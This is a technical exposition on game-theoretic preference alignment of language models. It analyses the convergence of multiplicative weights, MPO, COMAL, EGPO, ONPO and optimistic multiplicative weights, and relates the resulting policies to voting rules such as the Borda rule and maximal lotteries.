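The formula for KL(π′ ‖ π_(t+1)) also explains why the average can converge while the last policy doesn't. In the previous section's example of a unanimous three-response cycle, the policy started with A at 50% and B and C at 25% each. One update with η = 1 changed this to A at 49.8%, B at 22.0% and C at 28.2%, which moved the policy away from the uniform equilibrium and raised the KL divergence from 0.0566 to 0.0605.

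Although A has come down slightly and C has gone up, B was already too rare and has lost more than A. The uniform policy ties with every opponent, so the whole rise comes from the logarithm at the end of the formula. SPPO leaves out this logarithm when it replaces the normalising constant.

Near the equilibrium, each update multiplies the KL divergence by about 1 + η²/12. With η = 1, the divergence doubles roughly every nine updates, and the policy circles the equilibrium about once every 22. With smaller steps the policy still spirals outward, but more slowly; at η = 0.1, the divergence takes about 830 updates to double. In the 277-update run above, with the step size of 0.2 set by the bound, the final policy's divergence is roughly double the starting policy's, although the mixture's gap is guaranteed to be below 0.1.

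*Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) cites two further results showing that this update's policies can behave chaotically in the formal sense and that its regret can grow as fast as √T, even in games with two actions per player. A faster general rate therefore requires a different update.

### Solving a sequence of regularised games

In each round, Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) and COMAL solve the game regularised towards the current reference ρ, then use the solution as the next reference.

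The solution π of one round satisfies the equilibrium condition from the previous section:

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

This update is the same as multiplicative weights with η = 1/τ, except that it scores each response against the new policy instead of the old one.

That change is enough to stop the spiral. Substituting the condition into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any opponent π′,

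KL(π′ ‖ π) = KL(π′ ‖ ρ) − KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/τ) · [P(π′ ≻ π) − ½]

The logarithm that pushed the policy outwards has become −KL(π ‖ ρ), which is never positive. Now let π′ be an equilibrium π* of the original game. It wins at least half the time against every policy, so the last bracket is at least zero and

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ KL(π* ‖ ρ) − KL(π ‖ ρ)

The policy's distance to the original equilibrium never rises, and it falls whenever the policy moves. Liu and colleagues prove this for every penalty strength τ above zero, so trainers can change τ between rounds and don't have to reduce it on a schedule.

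From the same starting policy, one exact round with τ = 1 lowers the divergence from 0.0566 to 0.0529. Near the equilibrium, each round divides the divergence by about 1 + 1/(12τ²), or about nine at τ = 0.1, whereas multiplicative weights multiplies it by a factor of the same form. Lowering τ weakens the penalty, so each round reduces the divergence more but is harder to solve.

For the inner problem, Wang and colleagues use *magnetic mirror descent*, in which the reference model acts as a magnet. In a preference game each step of the solver is

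π_(k+1)(y) ∝ [π_k(y) · ρ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_k))]^(1/(1+ητ))

The distance to the round's solution shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ητ) per step if η is small enough relative to τ. Any other solver with last-iterate convergence, such as Nash-MD, would also work. COMAL uses mirror descent in its theory and INPO in its practical implementation.

A distance that never rises could still stop falling before it reaches zero. Liu and colleagues rule this out in three stages. Summing the inequality over all rounds shows that the total of KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t) is at most KL(π* ‖ π_1), so the change between rounds must shrink to zero, and a further round would leave any limiting policy unchanged. Every response in such a policy's support must have the same win probability against the policy. These probabilities average ½, so each equals ½, and if the support contains every available response, no opponent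 can win more than half the time. The limit is then an equilibrium, so the distance to it never rises either, and the whole sequence converges to it.

This theorem guarantees that the last policy eventually converges, but it doesn't bound the number of rounds needed. Summing the identity over T rounds, as in the analysis of multiplicative weights, shows that the mixture averaging the policies from those rounds has a duality gap of at most 2τD/T. With D = 100 and τ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1 after 20 rounds, although each round may need tens of thousands of inner updates.

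### COMAL's assumption about support

The proof that a limit policy is an equilibrium if a further round leaves it unchanged requires that policy to have full support. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the original game has an equilibrium with the same support as the initial model. If a response's probability fell to zero during training, the KL divergence from this equilibrium would grow without bound, which the inequality rules out. Both the October 2024 and ICLR 2026 versions of their paper make this assumption.

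They call the assumption mild, and it is weaker than the bounded log-probabilities that INPO and Direct Nash Optimization assume, but it still excludes ordinary cases. No response can win more than half the time against an equilibrium, and the responses the equilibrium uses win half the time on average, so each of them wins exactly half. If an equilibrium had the initial model's full support, every response the model can produce would therefore have to tie with it. A language model gives almost every string a positive probability, so a string of random characters would have to win half its comparisons against the equilibrium. The assumption also fails whenever one response beats every other, as in the earlier example in which 80% of people prefer A to B.

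COMAL still works in that example, where three rounds raised A from 10% to 99.9%. The inequality holds for any equilibrium within the initial model's support. Wang and colleagues state their convergence theorem for MPO without COMAL's assumption, requiring only that the first reference give every response a positive probability. They describe the equilibrium of a preference game as unique, but if everyone is indifferent between all responses, every policy is an equilibrium. Their lemma avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the nearest equilibrium. The support condition therefore seems to be a requirement of COMAL's proof more than of the procedure.

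According to the ICLR 2026 version of COMAL, MPO's theory requires each game to be solved exactly, but Wang and colleagues list an additional theorem for approximate solutions. COMAL allows an error in round t that shrinks like 1/t⁴. Its inner solver converges exponentially, so the number of inner updates in round t only has to grow with log t.

The theorem's constants, however, allow only tiny errors. For three responses with a uniform initial policy and a uniform equilibrium, the KL error in the first round can be at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, near the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. With 100 equally likely responses, the maximum is around e^(−92,500). The constants are probably very loose, but no fine-tuning run could achieve errors this small. The theorem therefore shows that exact solutions aren't necessary, but not how much error is acceptable in practice.

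### Looking one step ahead

Solving a whole game is an expensive way to find out what the next opponent will be. An *extragradient* method estimates it with a trial step. EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, first makes the same update as INPO, which gives a provisional policy π_(t+½). It then goes back to π_t and repeats the update with the provisional policy as the opponent:

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ητ) · π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_(t+½)))

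In the three-response cycle, the corrected step reduces the divergence almost as much as an exact round does. With η = 1 and no penalty, the trial step raises the policy's divergence from 0.0566 to 0.0605, as before. The corrected step ends at 0.0530, compared with 0.0529 for the exact solution with τ = 1.

The theorems for EGPO keep a fixed reference model and a positive penalty. For the regularised game, Zhou and colleagues prove that the distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update, as long as η is at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of available responses. They reach the original game by making τ small. With a uniform reference, the bias bound from the previous section limits the gap of the regularised equilibrium to 2τ · log n. Setting

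τ = ε/(4 · log n)

uses up half of the permitted gap ε. The updates then have to bring the policy close enough to the regularised equilibrium to stay within the other half. This takes on the order of 1/(ητ) updates, up to logarithmic factors, and since τ is proportional to ε, the total is Õ(1/(ηε)). The guarantee covers the last policy.

Liu and colleagues obtain a similar result with ordinary mirror descent, but it needs Õ(1/ε²) updates. Mirror descent must shrink its step size along with τ, so a small τ slows convergence both directly and through the smaller steps. For three responses and ε = 0.1, τ is about 0.023, and the bound on the distance halves every 214 updates for EGPO and every 1,340 for mirror descent.

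The advantage disappears as the number of responses n grows, because EGPO's permitted step size η is roughly 1/(2n). With 1,000 responses and the same ε, the distance halves every 383,000 updates under EGPO's bound and every 53,000 under the bound for mirror descent. Zhou and colleagues' comparison table lists EGPO at Õ(1/ε), which omits the factor 1/η. For text, where n is extremely large, that factor dominates the bound.

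The result for the original game also assumes exact win probabilities. With noisy estimates of variance σ², the regularised theorem allows a permanent error of up to 4σ² · log(3n)/τ in KL divergence, which grows as τ shrinks. In the three-response example, keeping this error below 0.01 would take about 9,700 comparisons per response at each step.

### Which theorem applies to ONPO

Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), the method in the second paper by Zhang and colleagues, also looks ahead, but it reuses the win rates from the previous round as its prediction. It keeps an auxiliary policy π′_t and updates

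π_t(y) ∝ π′_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_(t−1)))

π′_(t+1)(y) ∝ π′_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

Both fits can use the same batch of comparisons, whereas each full EGPO update needs feedback on two successive policies. These formulas use the reference model only as a starting point.

The sources appear to disagree about what this method achieves. Zhang and colleagues claim linear convergence of the last iterate, meaning that the distance shrinks by a constant factor per update. The later table by Chen and colleagues marks ONPO as average-iterate only, as does the table by Zhou and colleagues. The games aren't the source of the disagreement, because all of the theorems in the ONPO paper concern the original game. (INPO's last-iterate theorem is different: it concerns the regularised game and relies on the penalty.)

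The disagreement comes from two separate theorems about ONPO. One bounds the duality gap of the average policy at order 1/T, or Õ(1/ε) updates. Both tables list this rate, and Chen and colleagues define their last-iterate column as applying to the rate in the same row, so their "no" is correct. The other theorem, which both tables omit, establishes that the last policy converges linearly if the equilibrium is unique. Zhang and colleagues take its proof directly from a 2020 analysis by Wei and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' table also lists the same pair of updates under the name optimistic multiplicative weights, the subject of the next section, and gives that row a "yes" based on a new theorem that doesn't require uniqueness.

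The ONPO theorem's contribution depends on how often the equilibrium is unique. Chen and colleagues say that preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. This is to be expected for text. If two wordings of an answer do equally well against every response, and an equilibrium uses one of them, moving any share of its probability to the other gives another equilibrium.

The theorem for the average policy needs no such condition. Its proof begins with a regret bound, which *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) sets out in its February 2025 version:

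KL(π′ ‖ π′_1)/η + η · Σ_t (change in win rates)² − (1/(4η)) · Σ_t (change in policy)²

Win rates can't change by more than the policy does, so for η up to ½ the negative sum cancels the positive one, apart from at most a first term. Regret then stays constant instead of growing like √T, and dividing by T gives the faster rate. The paper states a final bound of 4√D/T, but with η capped at ½, the first term alone is up to 2D, so this argument seems to give at least 4D/T when D is above 1. The rate in T is the same, but for D = 100 the two bounds differ by a factor of ten.

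### Rates and the cost of an update

Most of the methods in these theorems define the next policy as the minimiser of a loss, so each update requires an inner optimisation that can take many training steps. This is called *nested optimisation*. Stopping the inner loop early leaves an error that most of the proofs don't account for. Zhou and colleagues avoid the inner loop by showing that an EGPO update equals a single gradient step on an online form of the identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss, a squared-error relative of DPO. The same approach works for multiplicative weights.

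The equivalence requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all available responses. Uniformly drawn text would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sample from the current model in their experiments. They use a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and restrict each choice to the ten most likely tokens. Removing the inner loop therefore introduces a different approximation.

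| Method | Updates to reach a gap of ε in the original game | Policy covered | Nested optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Õ(1/ε²) | average | no |
| SPO | Õ(1/ε²) | average | yes |
| SPPO | Õ(1/ε²) | average | yes |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Õ(1/ε²) if every fit is exact | average | yes |
| ONPO | Õ(1/ε) | average | yes |
| ONPO, unique equilibrium | proportional to log(1/ε) | last | yes |
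| MPO, moving reference | no rate | last | yes |
| COMAL, moving reference | no rate | last | yes |
| Mirror descent, fixed reference, τ proportional to ε | Õ(1/ε²) | last | yes |
| EGPO, fixed uniform reference, τ proportional to ε | Õ(1/(ηε)) | last | no |

Chen and colleagues list MPO's last policy as converging in Õ(1/ε²) steps, while Zhou and colleagues list it only as converging eventually. Both entries are defensible because they describe different procedures. MPO's inner solver needs on the order of 1/τ² steps, so running it once against a fixed reference, with τ proportional to ε, takes Õ(1/ε²) steps. MPO as designed moves the reference, and Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges but give no rate.

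## A convergence proof with no penalty: optimistic multiplicative weights

The last policy of *optimistic multiplicative weights* (OMWU) can reach an equilibrium of the original game without averaging policies or solving penalised games along the way. Its only KL term limits the size of each step. OMWU uses the same pair of updates as ONPO. Daskalakis and Panageas first proved that the last policy converges in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), but they gave no rate and assumed that the game has only one equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove an exponential rate, assuming instead that some equilibrium has full support.

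### The optimistic correction

Write a policy as π(y) ∝ exp(θ(y)), and let Pπ be the list of margins, meaning each response's win probability against π minus one half. In the form that Chen and colleagues use for their experiments, round t is

θ_(t+½) = θ_t + η · Pπ_(t−½)

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + η · Pπ_(t+½)

The first line produces a provisional policy, with last round's margins as a forecast of this round's. The second line goes back to θ_t and takes the real step, with margins measured against the provisional policy. (An earlier pair of equations in the paper gives a different rule, apparently through a misprint.)

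In the unanimous three-response cycle, A again starts at 50% and B and C at 25% each, with η = 1. Because there is no earlier round, the first forecast uses the starting policy. Against that policy, A has a margin of 0, B −0.125 and C 0.125. The provisional policy is therefore the one that plain multiplicative weights would reach, with A at 49.8%, B at 22.0% and C at 28.2%. Against the provisional policy, A's margin falls to −0.031 because C has become more common and B rarer, while B's margin is now −0.108 and C's is 0.139. The real step uses these margins, so A starts to fall one round sooner and B loses less than under plain multiplicative weights.

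| Update | KL divergence, multiplicative weights | KL divergence, OMWU | OMWU policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0566 | 0.0566 | 50.0%, 25.0%, 25.0% |
| 1 | 0.0605 | 0.0530 | 48.6%, 22.5%, 28.8% |
| 2 | 0.0649 | 0.0489 | 45.8%, 21.1%, 33.1% |
| 3 | 0.0698 | 0.0446 | 42.0%, 20.7%, 37.3% |

Near the equilibrium, each OMWU update multiplies the divergence by (1 + √(1 − η²/3))/2. For small steps this is about 1 − η²/12, which is almost as far below 1 as the factor for multiplicative weights is above it. At η = 1 the OMWU factor is 0.908, so the divergence halves about every seven updates.

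### The theorem and its proof

Let L be the largest entry of P in absolute value, which is at most ½. Suppose that some equilibrium gives every available response a positive probability, and that ηL is below ½. Chen and colleagues' theorem says that after a burn-in of T updates,

KL(π* ‖ π_t) ≤ ε · exp(−c · (t − T))

where π* is an equilibrium of the original game, ε is its smallest probability, and c is of order η²ε³C_P². The constant C_P describes how clearly the game signals an error. It is the smallest possible ratio between a policy's largest margin, in absolute value, and the policy's total difference in probability from the nearest equilibrium. The squared duality gap is at most 4L times the KL divergence, so the gap also shrinks exponentially. There is no τ in the bound, and no bias in the limit.

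The first step of the proof is to identify which equilibrium the policy approaches. An equilibrium π* with full support ties with every response, so Pπ* = 0, and the same then holds for every other equilibrium. Each update therefore changes KL(π* ‖ π_t) by the same amount for every equilibrium π*, so the equilibrium closest to the initial model stays closest throughout.

Suppose the cycle also includes A′, a paraphrase of A that ties with A and has the same record against B and C. Any split of A's one-third probability between A and A′ is then an equilibrium. A and A′ have equal margins in every round, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If the initial model gives A four times as often as A′, the limit does too, with probabilities of 26.7% and 6.7%. The initial model therefore determines which of these equilibria is reached, even though no penalty refers to it.

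The distance to this target obeys an exact formula:

KL(π* ‖ π_(t+1)) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_(t+½) ‖ π_t) + KL(π_(t+½) ‖ π_(t+1))

The first subtracted term is the length of the trial step, and the last term is the forecast error. In the first round of the example, they are 0.0039 and 0.0003, so the divergence falls from 0.0566 to 0.0530. Plain multiplicative weights has no trial step, so only the positive term remains.

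A forecast is good if the provisional policy changed little since the previous round. Chen and colleagues therefore add a small term for the last forecast error:

Θ_t = KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 4η²L² · KL(π_t ‖ π_(t−½))

This quantity falls in every round, by at least 1 − 4η²L² times the KL divergences of the two moves, from π_t to π_(t+½) and on to π_(t+1). The limit on the step size comes from here, since the factor has to be positive. (η = 1 in the cycle lies exactly on the boundary that the theorem excludes, although the example converges anyway.)

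We still have to show that Θ_t can't stall. If a common response has a large margin in either direction, the policy moves a lot and Θ_t drops. The hard case is a policy that is nearly balanced among its common responses but loses to a rare one. The policy hardly moves, because the update multiplies a probability that is close to zero. But the rare response's log-probability still rises by roughly η times its margin in each round, so the response eventually becomes common.

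To capture this escape, Chen and colleagues introduce a second quantity, Φ_t. It is a rescaled sum of each response's margin times the logarithm of its probability relative to equilibrium. While the policy barely changes, Φ_t keeps moving in one direction, at a rate proportional to the square of the largest margin. But Φ_t is bounded, because Θ_t limits how small any probability can be, so the stall must end. They use a weighted sum of Θ_t and Φ_t to show how soon.

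Once Θ_t is below ε, every response has probability at least a fixed fraction of ε. From then on, the policy moves in proportion to any remaining margin, and the distance shrinks exponentially.

In the escape step, the appendix mistakenly omits Φ_t from its definition of the combined quantity, which makes the lemma that follows false. For example, when the policy is very close to "always A", C has a margin of almost ½ while Θ_t barely changes. The main text includes Φ_t, and the argument then appears to work, though perhaps not with the stated dependence on η.

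Convergence doesn't depend on this repair, because only the length of the burn-in rests on Chen and colleagues' argument. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves in a different way that the last policy converges in every zero-sum game if η is below 1/(3L). The difficult step was to rule out a limit policy that could be beaten by a response to which it gives zero probability. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the proof of that step, which shows that the probability of such a response would grow by a fixed factor in every round the policy spent near the limit. Orabona gives no rate, but if the limit has full support, the eigenvalue calculation that gave the factor of 0.908 for the cycle also gives an exponential rate.

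### Which preference games qualify

The theorem's assumption is essentially the same as COMAL's, and it fails in the same way whenever one response beats all the others. It therefore fails for Bradley–Terry preferences with distinct scores, because the top-scoring response is a strict Condorcet winner. It also fails if only some scores are equal, because a top-scoring response still beats every full-support policy. Within the Bradley–Terry model, the theorem covers only the case where all scores are equal and there is nothing to learn.

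Games with cycles often have no full-support equilibrium either. Such an equilibrium is a positive solution of Pπ = 0. Transposing a preference matrix reverses every sign, so with n responses det P = (−1)ⁿ · det P. If n is odd, the determinant must be zero and a non-zero solution exists. If n is even, the determinant of a generic preference matrix is non-zero, so the only solution is π = 0, which isn't a policy, and the game has no full-support equilibrium.

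For odd n, the solution may mix positive and negative entries. Suppose a fair coin decides the winner of each pair, independently of the size of the majority. Reversing all of one response's comparisons flips the sign of its entry in the solution. Such reversals turn any generic matrix into 2^(n−1) equally likely matrices, and exactly one of them has a solution whose entries all have the same sign. The chance of a full-support equilibrium is therefore 1 in 4 for three responses and 1 in 256 for nine. The chance is probably even smaller for human preferences, because they are more consistent than coin tosses.

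The theorem behind ONPO's last-iterate guarantee covers some of the excluded games. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that OMWU converges exponentially if the equilibrium is unique, whether or not it has full support. The theorem assumes a uniform starting policy and a step size of at most ⅛ for payoffs between −1 and 1. The policy approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/t at first, then exponentially once it is close.

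A strict Condorcet winner satisfies the proof's condition. In the earlier example, where 80% of people prefer A to B, OMWU updates the policy exactly as plain multiplicative weights does, because the difference between A's and B's margins does not depend on the policy.

Daskalakis and Panageas note that zero-sum games with several equilibria have measure zero, so a random payoff matrix almost never has more than one equilibrium. Preference games over text are probably an exception, because paraphrases can be interchangeable.

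Neither theorem gives a rate for a game with several equilibria, none of which has full support. Preference games over text are probably of this kind, since a language model can produce both interchangeable good answers and nonsense that loses to all of them. Orabona's theorem still guarantees convergence in such games, and in simple cases convergence is fast. For example, if two equally good wordings beat a third response by the same margin, the third response's odds shrink by a constant factor per update.

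### How long the burn-in lasts

Leaving aside an unspecified constant and a correction for very small steps, Chen and colleagues bound the burn-in by

T ≈ D³ · (ηL)² · n² / ((1 − 4η²L²) · C_P⁴ · ε⁶)

where D is the KL divergence of the initial policy from π*. The smallest of n probabilities can't exceed 1/n, so n²/ε⁶ is at least n⁸. That is 10⁸ for ten responses and 10¹⁶ for a hundred. C_P is at most ½, which adds a further factor of at least 16.

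Wei and colleagues' constants are far worse. In Chen and colleagues' restatement, Wei and colleagues' burn-in contains the factor n^(4/ε), which is at least 10⁴⁰ for ten responses. The exponent reflects how rare a response can become. Starting from a uniform policy, D is at most log n, which allows a response's probability to fall to roughly n^(−1/ε). Chen and colleagues replace the exponential factor with a polynomial one by tracking the logarithm of the response's probability instead of the probability itself.

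They also say that neither of their bounds is tight. In the unanimous cycle, where ε is ⅓ and C_P is ⅜, the divergence halves every 32 updates when η = ½. The theorem's final rate, with its unspecified constant set to 1, is more than ten times slower. Their numerical tests use a step size above the theorem's limit, and they ran no language model because they lacked the computing resources.

The average policy, whose gap shrinks like 1/T as in the ONPO analysis, has a much better guarantee. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, which is another name for OMWU, lists a bound on the two players' combined regret. For a preference game and a uniform start, it limits the average policy's duality gap to

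(4 · log n + 1) / (2T)

With ten responses, 52 updates guarantee a gap below 0.1. No comparable guarantee that covers every game is possible for the last policy.

### Games that take arbitrarily long

Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, construct a game in which each of the two players has two actions. The table gives the first player's loss, which is the second player's gain, for a small positive number δ:

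| | Second player's action 1 | Second player's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player's action 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| First player's action 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the first player chooses action 2 with probability δ/(1 + δ), which is close to zero. Training from a uniform start soon moves the first player to action 1 and the second player towards action 2. The second player then gains by returning to action 1, but by at most δ per round, so the return takes on the order of 1/δ rounds.

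Meanwhile the first player's action 1 keeps winning, and θ adds up the wins. By the time the second player reaches its equilibrium mix, the first player almost never plays its other action. Cancelling the total takes about another 1/δ rounds, and the second player overshoots in the meantime. With δ = 0.01, the probability of the first player's action 1 came within about e^(−50) of 1, and Cai and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision to simulate the run correctly.

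They prove that the last policies still have a duality gap above a fixed constant at some point after roughly 1/δ rounds. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can fall to zero for all games.

This isn't a preference game as it stands, because the two players have different roles. But it is easy to turn it into one with four responses. Let each response be a pair (i, j), with i an action for the first player and j one for the second, and write ℓ for the loss in the table. Set

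P((i, j) ≻ (i′, j′)) = ½ + ½ · [ℓ(i′, j) − ℓ(i, j′)]

The margin of a pair (i, j) is the sum of a term for i and a term for j. OMWU exponentiates this sum, so a policy that starts uniform remains a product of two separate strategies. These strategies follow Cai and colleagues' dynamics exactly, with half the step size and the same duality gap. OMWU can therefore converge arbitrarily slowly in preference games.

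Chen and colleagues' theorem applies to this four-response game because the equilibrium the policy approaches has full support, with a smallest probability of about δ/2. For any fixed δ, the last policy eventually converges exponentially, but the burn-in grows without limit as δ shrinks. This is consistent with the lower bound, which rules out a single rate for all games, because the theorem's rate depends on the game. The lower bound also limits how far the theorem can be improved, since the burn-in must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε⁶ in the theorem.

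Cai and colleagues trace the delay to a lack of *forgetfulness*, since θ gives the first round's margins the same weight as the latest. A KL penalty to a fixed reference model removes this problem because the penalised update raises the previous policy to the power 1 − ητ, which makes the influence of old margins decay geometrically. Mirror descent's guaranteed rate therefore holds in this game too, but the equilibrium is biased.

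### Forgetting without a penalty

Optimistic gradient descent–ascent uses the same forecast as OMWU but adds the margins directly to the probabilities, then projects the result to the nearest probability distribution. The projection cuts off negative values at zero, so a losing response doesn't build up a long record of losses that it must later reverse. Wei and colleagues prove, without assuming a unique equilibrium, that the method converges exponentially. Cai and colleagues cite a slower rate for the last policy's gap, of order 1/√T, with constants that depend only on the size of the game and its payoffs.

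In Wei and colleagues' tests on random 32-by-32 games, both methods converged exponentially, and the gradient method was generally faster. Chen and colleagues rule out the gradient method for language models because a neural network can't carry out the projection.

Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a classical model of evolving populations, let absent responses return. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, turn them into a learning algorithm. Write m(y) for the margin of response y and [m]₊ for a margin with negative values set to zero. In a preference game the update is

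π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y) + η_t · ([m(y)]₊ − π_t(y) · S), where S = Σ_y [m(y)]₊

The update adds probability to every response that beats the current policy, however rare, in proportion to its margin, then scales all probabilities down by a common factor so that they sum to one. If the policy is "always A" in the unanimous cycle, one update with η = 1 moves half of the probability to C, whereas OMWU could never raise C's probability from exactly zero.

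The proof that these dynamics converge is short. Let Γ be half the sum of the squared positive margins, so that Γ is zero only at an equilibrium. In continuous time,

dΓ/dt = [m]₊ᵀ P [m]₊ − 2SΓ = −2SΓ

The first term vanishes because P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one. Γ therefore falls as long as any response beats the policy, with no condition on support or uniqueness. For the discrete update with shrinking steps, Zhang and Stella prove that Γ falls like t^(−2/3). The duality gap is at most 2√(2Γ), so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ updates, more than it takes for the average policy of multiplicative weights.

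Zhang and Stella avoid a penalty because penalised methods with a moving reference need a penalty strength and a schedule for replacing the reference, and both are hard to tune if payoffs change. In a rock-paper-scissors game with continuously changing payoffs, their dynamics stayed closer to equilibrium than a penalised method did.

Noisy win-rate estimates weaken the guarantee. If each estimate has standard deviation σ, Γ may settle as high as ½ · (n − 1) · √n · σ. With ten responses, this bound is informative only if σ is below about 0.08, which requires about 40 comparisons per response in every round. The update also needs a margin for every available response, including those the model never produces, and no one can collect all of these for text.

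*Optimism Without Regularization* removes even the KL term that limits each step. In optimistic fictitious play, each player picks the best reply to all past rounds, with the latest round counted twice. The paper proves that total regret stays constant, so the average policy's gap shrinks like 1/T, but only for games with two actions per player and a unique equilibrium that uses both actions. No two-response preference game meets this condition, because either one response wins and the equilibrium uses it alone, or the two tie and every policy is an equilibrium.

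## Proofs about what the resulting policy gives its users

By definition, an equilibrium of the original game wins at least half the time against every other policy. This does not establish how well the policy serves the people whose preferences define the game. Theorists have studied this question in two ways. Some check whether the policy has the properties expected of a fair rule in voting theory. Others assume that each user has a hidden utility for each response, and calculate the average utility users get from the policy.

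### What remains of the 50% guarantee

The inequality behind the earlier bound on bias also shows how a penalty weakens this guarantee. Rearranged, it gives, for the regularised equilibrium π_τ and any opponent π′,

P(π_τ ≻ π′) ≥ ½ − τ · [KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref)]

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this inequality to show that penalising a policy's KL divergence and capping it lead to the same solutions. If π′ has no greater KL divergence from the reference model than the penalised equilibrium π_τ, the bracket is zero or negative, so π_τ wins against π′ at least half the time.

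In the earlier example with an 80% preference and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 69% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1.0 from the reference. "Always A" has a divergence of 2.3, so the inequality limits its win rate against the equilibrium to at most 63%. The actual rate is 59%. Every policy within a divergence of 1.0 gives A at most 69% of the time, so it wins at most half of its comparisons with the equilibrium.

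### Two voting rules

The equilibrium of the original game and the policy that RLHF reaches without a penalty both correspond to older rules from voting theory. The equilibrium is a maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that the equilibrium is a maximal lottery even when some people are indifferent, provided they then choose at random.

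Unpenalised RLHF follows the *Borda rule*, which selects the response with the highest average win rate. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let μ be the distribution from which trainers draw the responses for comparison. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that

average of P(y ≻ z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)), with z drawn from μ

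The left-hand side is the Borda score of y. The right-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), the same function for every response, so r(y) and the Borda score rank the responses in the same order. A KL penalty doesn't change this order, but the order then applies to how much each response's probability grows relative to the reference model, with the highest Borda score corresponding to the largest growth.

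Maura-Rivero and colleagues use an example with five voters to show how the maximal lottery and the Borda rule can disagree. Two voters rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always gives blue. But red collects seven pairwise votes, five of them against green, while blue collects six, so the Borda rule gives red. Without green, both rules would give blue, so adding an option that nobody ranks first changes the outcome of RLHF. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on simulated votes of this kind, RLHF produced red almost every time and a self-play method produced blue.

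RLHF goes wrong when it fits the scores. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, red's fitted score is 0.31 above blue's, which implies that red beats blue 58% of the time, although the true figure is 40%. If the reference model gives each colour equally often, RLHF with τ = 0.1 gives red 95% of the time, and more often with a weaker penalty.

In the preference game, a weaker penalty has the opposite effect. With the same reference model, red's win rate against a policy exceeds blue's only if the policy gives green more than 20% of the time. A strong penalty keeps green above that level. At τ = 1, the regularised equilibrium gives red 37% of the time and blue 36%, which matches the Borda order. Below τ = 0.43, blue becomes the most likely response, and at τ = 0.1 the equilibrium gives it 64% of the time. As the penalty weakens, the regularised game moves from something like the Borda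 rule towards the maximal lottery.

The Borda rule is also sensitive to duplicates. A language model can word one answer in many ways, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings among the candidates can change the learned scores. Adding exact copies of an answer does not change a maximal lottery's choice between distinct answers, but adding near-copies can, however close they are.

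### Condorcet and Smith consistency

A method is *Condorcet consistent* if it gives the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. *Smith consistency* extends this to cycles. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group, and a Smith-consistent method gives only responses from this set. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, the Smith set is A, B and C, so a Smith-consistent method never gives D. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits earlier work with proving that the original game has both properties, as long as no two responses tie.

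They also examine how much this depends on using the raw win probability as the payoff, by replacing P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for a general function Ψ. The game is Condorcet consistent exactly when Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every losing probability t < ½ and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every winning probability t > ½. For continuous Ψ, Smith consistency also requires the symmetry condition Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½). Neither property requires the payoff to rise with the size of the majority. The log-odds function, log(t/(1 − t)), satisfies both sets of conditions. With Bradley–Terry preferences, it makes the payoff the difference between the two responses' scores, and the game becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

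A KL penalty isn't a function of the win probability, so these theorems don't cover it. The regularised equilibrium has full support, so by definition it can't satisfy either form of consistency exactly. The Condorcet winner needn't even be the most likely response, as the earlier example with a 60% majority showed.

An approximate form of Smith consistency does survive. Suppose that each member of the Smith set beats each outside response by a margin of at least δ, and that the regularised equilibrium gives outside responses a total share q. An opponent who copies this policy, but never gives an outside response, wins at least ½ + qδ of the time. The penalty allows an opponent to win at most ½ + τ · log(1/p), where p is the smallest reference probability. Therefore

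q ≤ τ · log(1/p) / δ

In the five-voter example, δ is 0.1, and at τ = 0.01 the bound limits red and green to a combined 11%. Like the bias bound it depends on, this limit quickly becomes useless as texts get longer.

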